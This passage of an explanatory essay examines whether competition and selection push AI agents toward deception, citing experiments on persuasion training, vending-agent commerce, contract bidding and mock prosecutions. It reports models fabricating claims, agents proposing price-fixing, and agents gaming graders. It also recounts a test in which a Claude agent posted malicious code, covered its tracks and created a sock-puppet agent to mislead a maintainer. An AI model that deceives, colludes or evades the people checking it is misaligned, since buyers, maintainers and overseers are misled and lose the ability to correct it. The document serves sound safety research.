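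### Training agents to cooperate

Developers could also reward cooperation from the start. In one of Ngo's proposals, a planner knows the task and a worker does not, so the worker succeeds only by paying attention to the planner. If the worker is also more powerful than the planner, it gets used to taking instructions from a weaker agent, as a capable AI would have to do with people.

Sourbut connects this with a biological theory of how altruism can evolve. A simple version, not taken from his account, shows the condition. Helping a partner costs c and gives the partner b. Helpers meet other helpers with probability p, and selfish agents meet helpers with probability q. Helpers do better than selfish agents if

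b · p − c > b · q, or b · (p − q) > c.

Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. If everyone meets partners at random, p equals q and selfish agents come out ahead. If helpers meet helpers 70% of the time and selfish agents meet them 30% of the time, b(p − q) is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is greater than c, so helpers come out ahead. Animals that help can meet other helpers more often by recognising relatives or remembering who behaved well, and developers of a simulation can decide who meets whom.

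Cooperative training has shown some practical benefit. The agents that Jha and colleagues trained across many kitchens worked well with people they had never met. But cooking together rewards both partners equally, so neither has a reason to cheat. Sourbut asks how developers could be sure that agents which learned to cooperate mostly with other agents would also cooperate with people. The agents might instead cooperate with one another at people's expense, as companies do when they fix prices.

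### Creativity and control

Both remedies restrict what agents can learn, which may defeat the purpose of open-ended training. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between control and creativity. People use open-ended search to get results they could not have specified in advance, but they cannot easily write safety rules for results they did not foresee. One harmless example is the hide-and-seek experiment in which seekers unexpectedly learned to ride on boxes. Tight limits would prevent more harmful surprises, but probably many useful ones too.

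Even without competition, an environment generator or a novelty search can produce things its designers did not expect, so giving up competition would remove only some of the risk. Hughes and colleagues also treat safety as a problem for any open-ended system. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. Such a system would also be very hard for people to supervise.

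### Selection among AI systems in use

Competition may also shape AI systems after training, as companies and other users decide which to keep. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this could amount to natural selection. He relies on three conditions that biologists use:

- *Variation*: AI systems differ in their traits.
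- *Retention*: new systems resemble earlier ones, for instance because developers copy a design or train a model on another's output.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

If all three conditions hold, the traits that help systems spread will become more common, whether or not anyone wants them. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to favour systems that take over human work, deceive others and gain power. He doubts that the forces that make animals cooperate would protect people. An AI would have a reason to return favours only while people had something to offer, and it would be more closely related to other AIs than to humans.

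Even a small competitive advantage can make dishonest AI systems common. Suppose 1% of the AI sales agents in use exaggerate, and the extra business this wins makes their numbers grow 10% faster than those of honest agents in each round of purchases. After about 48 rounds, half of all sales agents would exaggerate, although no buyer had asked for a dishonest one.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet Hendrycks' minimal conditions while having little in common with evolution in the wild. The more that intelligent planners direct the selection, they argue, the less reason there is to expect selfish traits. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docile and obedient ones. Customers may likewise prefer AI systems that do as they are told, so even a ruthless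 market need not select for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing among themselves.

The two sides disagree about whether people can detect the harmful trait, as the example of the sales agents shows. If buyers could identify exaggerating agents and removed 20% of them in each round, the growth factor would fall from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 and the trait would die out. Domestication works when the breeder can see the trait. Breeders soon notice a dog that bites, but a model that misleads its user may seem especially helpful. Sourbut thinks dogs really did become receptive to what people want rather than just acting as if they had, but he also observes that an animal or a program could behave the same way for a long time in either case.

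The analogy with domestication is a good reason to reject the idea that selection must produce selfish machines. It is less reassuring about deception, because customers and developers select for behaviour they can observe, and they may not notice when a system deceives them.

### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how selection by an audience affects language models. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. One method trained the model to imitate the more popular version, and a second also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models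 to be truthful.

The table shows the second method's results on material not used in training. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's. GPT-4o classified messages as deceptive if they misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
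| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

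The best-known figure from the study, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, so more than 95% still passed the disinformation check. Competitive gains also didn't always come with more deception, even though nothing in the training discouraged it. Llama gained the most in sales with hardly any more misrepresentation, and on social media it became both more popular and more accurate.

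Training did make Llama's sales pitches more popular in at least one test. People preferred the trained version's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

El and Zou present this as the effect of market competition, but their experiment involved little competition. The two competing messages came from the same model, and no model replaced another. Training on separate ratings of each message would probably have had much the same effect. The audience also saw only the messages, without the product descriptions or articles, so it couldn't penalise false claims. The experiment shows that training a model to please people who can't check its claims often makes it less honest, but not that having a competitor makes this worse.

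### Rivals that deal with one another

Two experiments from 2026 put separate agents into direct competition. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents, usually four, that each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500, competed for the same customers and could email the others. The agents had instructions to run a profitable business but none about honesty or collusion.

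Across 20 simulations with 13 different models, the agents sent 2,583 emails. The researchers classed 12.6% as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained a false statement that the simulation's records contradicted, and about 21% involved collusion. One agent suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items to keep margins healthy. Training AIs to cooperate would need some way to exclude this kind of cooperation, which comes at other people's expense.

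Many of the false statements may have been mistakes. Agents claimed 137 times to have made payments they had not made, and each time they could have checked their bank records. The researchers' main classifier found no false claim of fact for which the agent's summarised reasoning confirmed an intention to mislead. However, these summaries leave out much of the reasoning, and for 69 emails that looked innocent, the summary showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something.

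An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If the usual chance were 10%, it would rise to about 15%. Agents that were low on stock also had higher odds. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, and misconduct became rarer over the year. More capable models were not more likely to exploit weaker ones. The first finding suggests that rivals may add to the effect of a bad incentive, because misconduct by one agent can prompt misconduct by another. But these are correlations, and Li and colleagues do not claim that one email caused the next.

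None of this came from competitive training. The agents' parameters did not change during the simulation, so competition could bring out bad behaviour but not turn it into a lasting motivation. The study also compared the models' performance with and without rivals, but only on profit.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents learned from competing by rewriting their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, each knowing its true abilities, costs and limits. A client chose between them using only what they said, and an auditor with access to the facts counted the falsehoods. After a session, agents reflected on what had happened and revised their written strategies.

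When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions before any revision and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more clearly. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The revised agents were far more successful, but most of the deception was present before they had learned anything from losing.

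Deceptive strategies also generalised better than honest ones. The researchers tried strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Qwen won every contract with a strategy developed to deceive, and 67% with one developed to be honest. A plausible reason is that a deceptive bidder can claim to meet any client's needs, while an honest bidder's case has to fit the particular job.

Guiding agents towards honesty did not make them honest either. When Gemini revised its strategy with honesty as the aim, it won every bid and fewer of its turns contained falsehoods. But the auditor counted more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 when the researchers gave no guidance. Ying and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

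Rivals could in principle keep each other honest by exposing lies, as Sutskever hopes they would in debate. In a version where bidders could question each other over several rounds and had not revised their strategies, at least one falsehood still appeared in 80–92% of sessions. Debate needs a judge who can check at least some of what the debaters say, but the client had no way to find out which bidder was right, so exposing a lie may have brought little benefit.

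### What competition adds to ordinary training

To find out what rivals contribute, we need to know how models behave when they train without any. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, provide the closest comparison. A model played the prosecutor in cases based on trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model. No one argued for the defence. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

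r = μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the probability of conviction the juror started with and μ₃ is the probability after the third turn.

With a juror who began at 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters. It also raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. A larger model showed the same pattern, and both models also invented more claims when persuading a house buyer or a patient, which they had not been trained to do. So a model can learn to invent claims without a competitor, and then do so in other settings.

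Some of the fabrications were not deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial. The researchers therefore trained a model to spot fabrications. It learned to do so almost perfectly but still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic that a judge model found in a trial. A prosecutor who moved the juror from 10% to 90% but used three kinds would score 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The penalty cut forbidden tactics by more than half, but persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave better results on both measures. The same penalty could be added to a contest between models, so at least some of the harm from competition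 may be avoidable.

Christiano's warning is also about ordinary training. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the concern that models learn to get high scores instead of to help people, and that they increasingly game the grading. Christiano gave an example from a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task, and ran into a person who maintained the project. The agent covered its tracks and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued for the request. In this account, the first agent had a goal and a means of deceiving the person in its way, but no rival.

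This behaviour is close to what Ngo expected from agents trained among competitors, and the second agent served as a kind of coalition partner. Ngo's conclusion could therefore be right even though these models did not learn the way he described, and avoiding competitive training would not be enough to make AI safe.

Competition could still make AI systems more dangerous in ways that these experiments do not measure. A model that practises on a fixed grader can stop improving at deception once it fools the grader every time. A rival that learns to detect lies would force it to tell better ones, just as an improving opponent makes a Go program stronger. Competition also rewards relative success, so an agent can gain by harming another as well as by doing better itself. An honest strategy that used to succeed may also fail once competitors cheat. These arguments are good reasons for concern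 about long training among rivals, but they are not experimental evidence.

Researchers could test this directly, and fairly simply, by adding a defence lawyer to the Old Bailey trials and training it alongside the prosecutor. They could then compare the prosecutor's inventions with those of a prosecutor trained alone for equally long. They could run the test once with a juror who sees the evidence list and once with a juror who does not. If the lawyer reduced the inventions only when the juror could check them, the quality of the judging would matter more than the presence of a rival. To test Ngo's fear about lasting motivations, they would also have to train both prosecutors in honest work afterwards, then see whether each lied when it could gain by it and saw no sign that anyone was watching.

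In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said he expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
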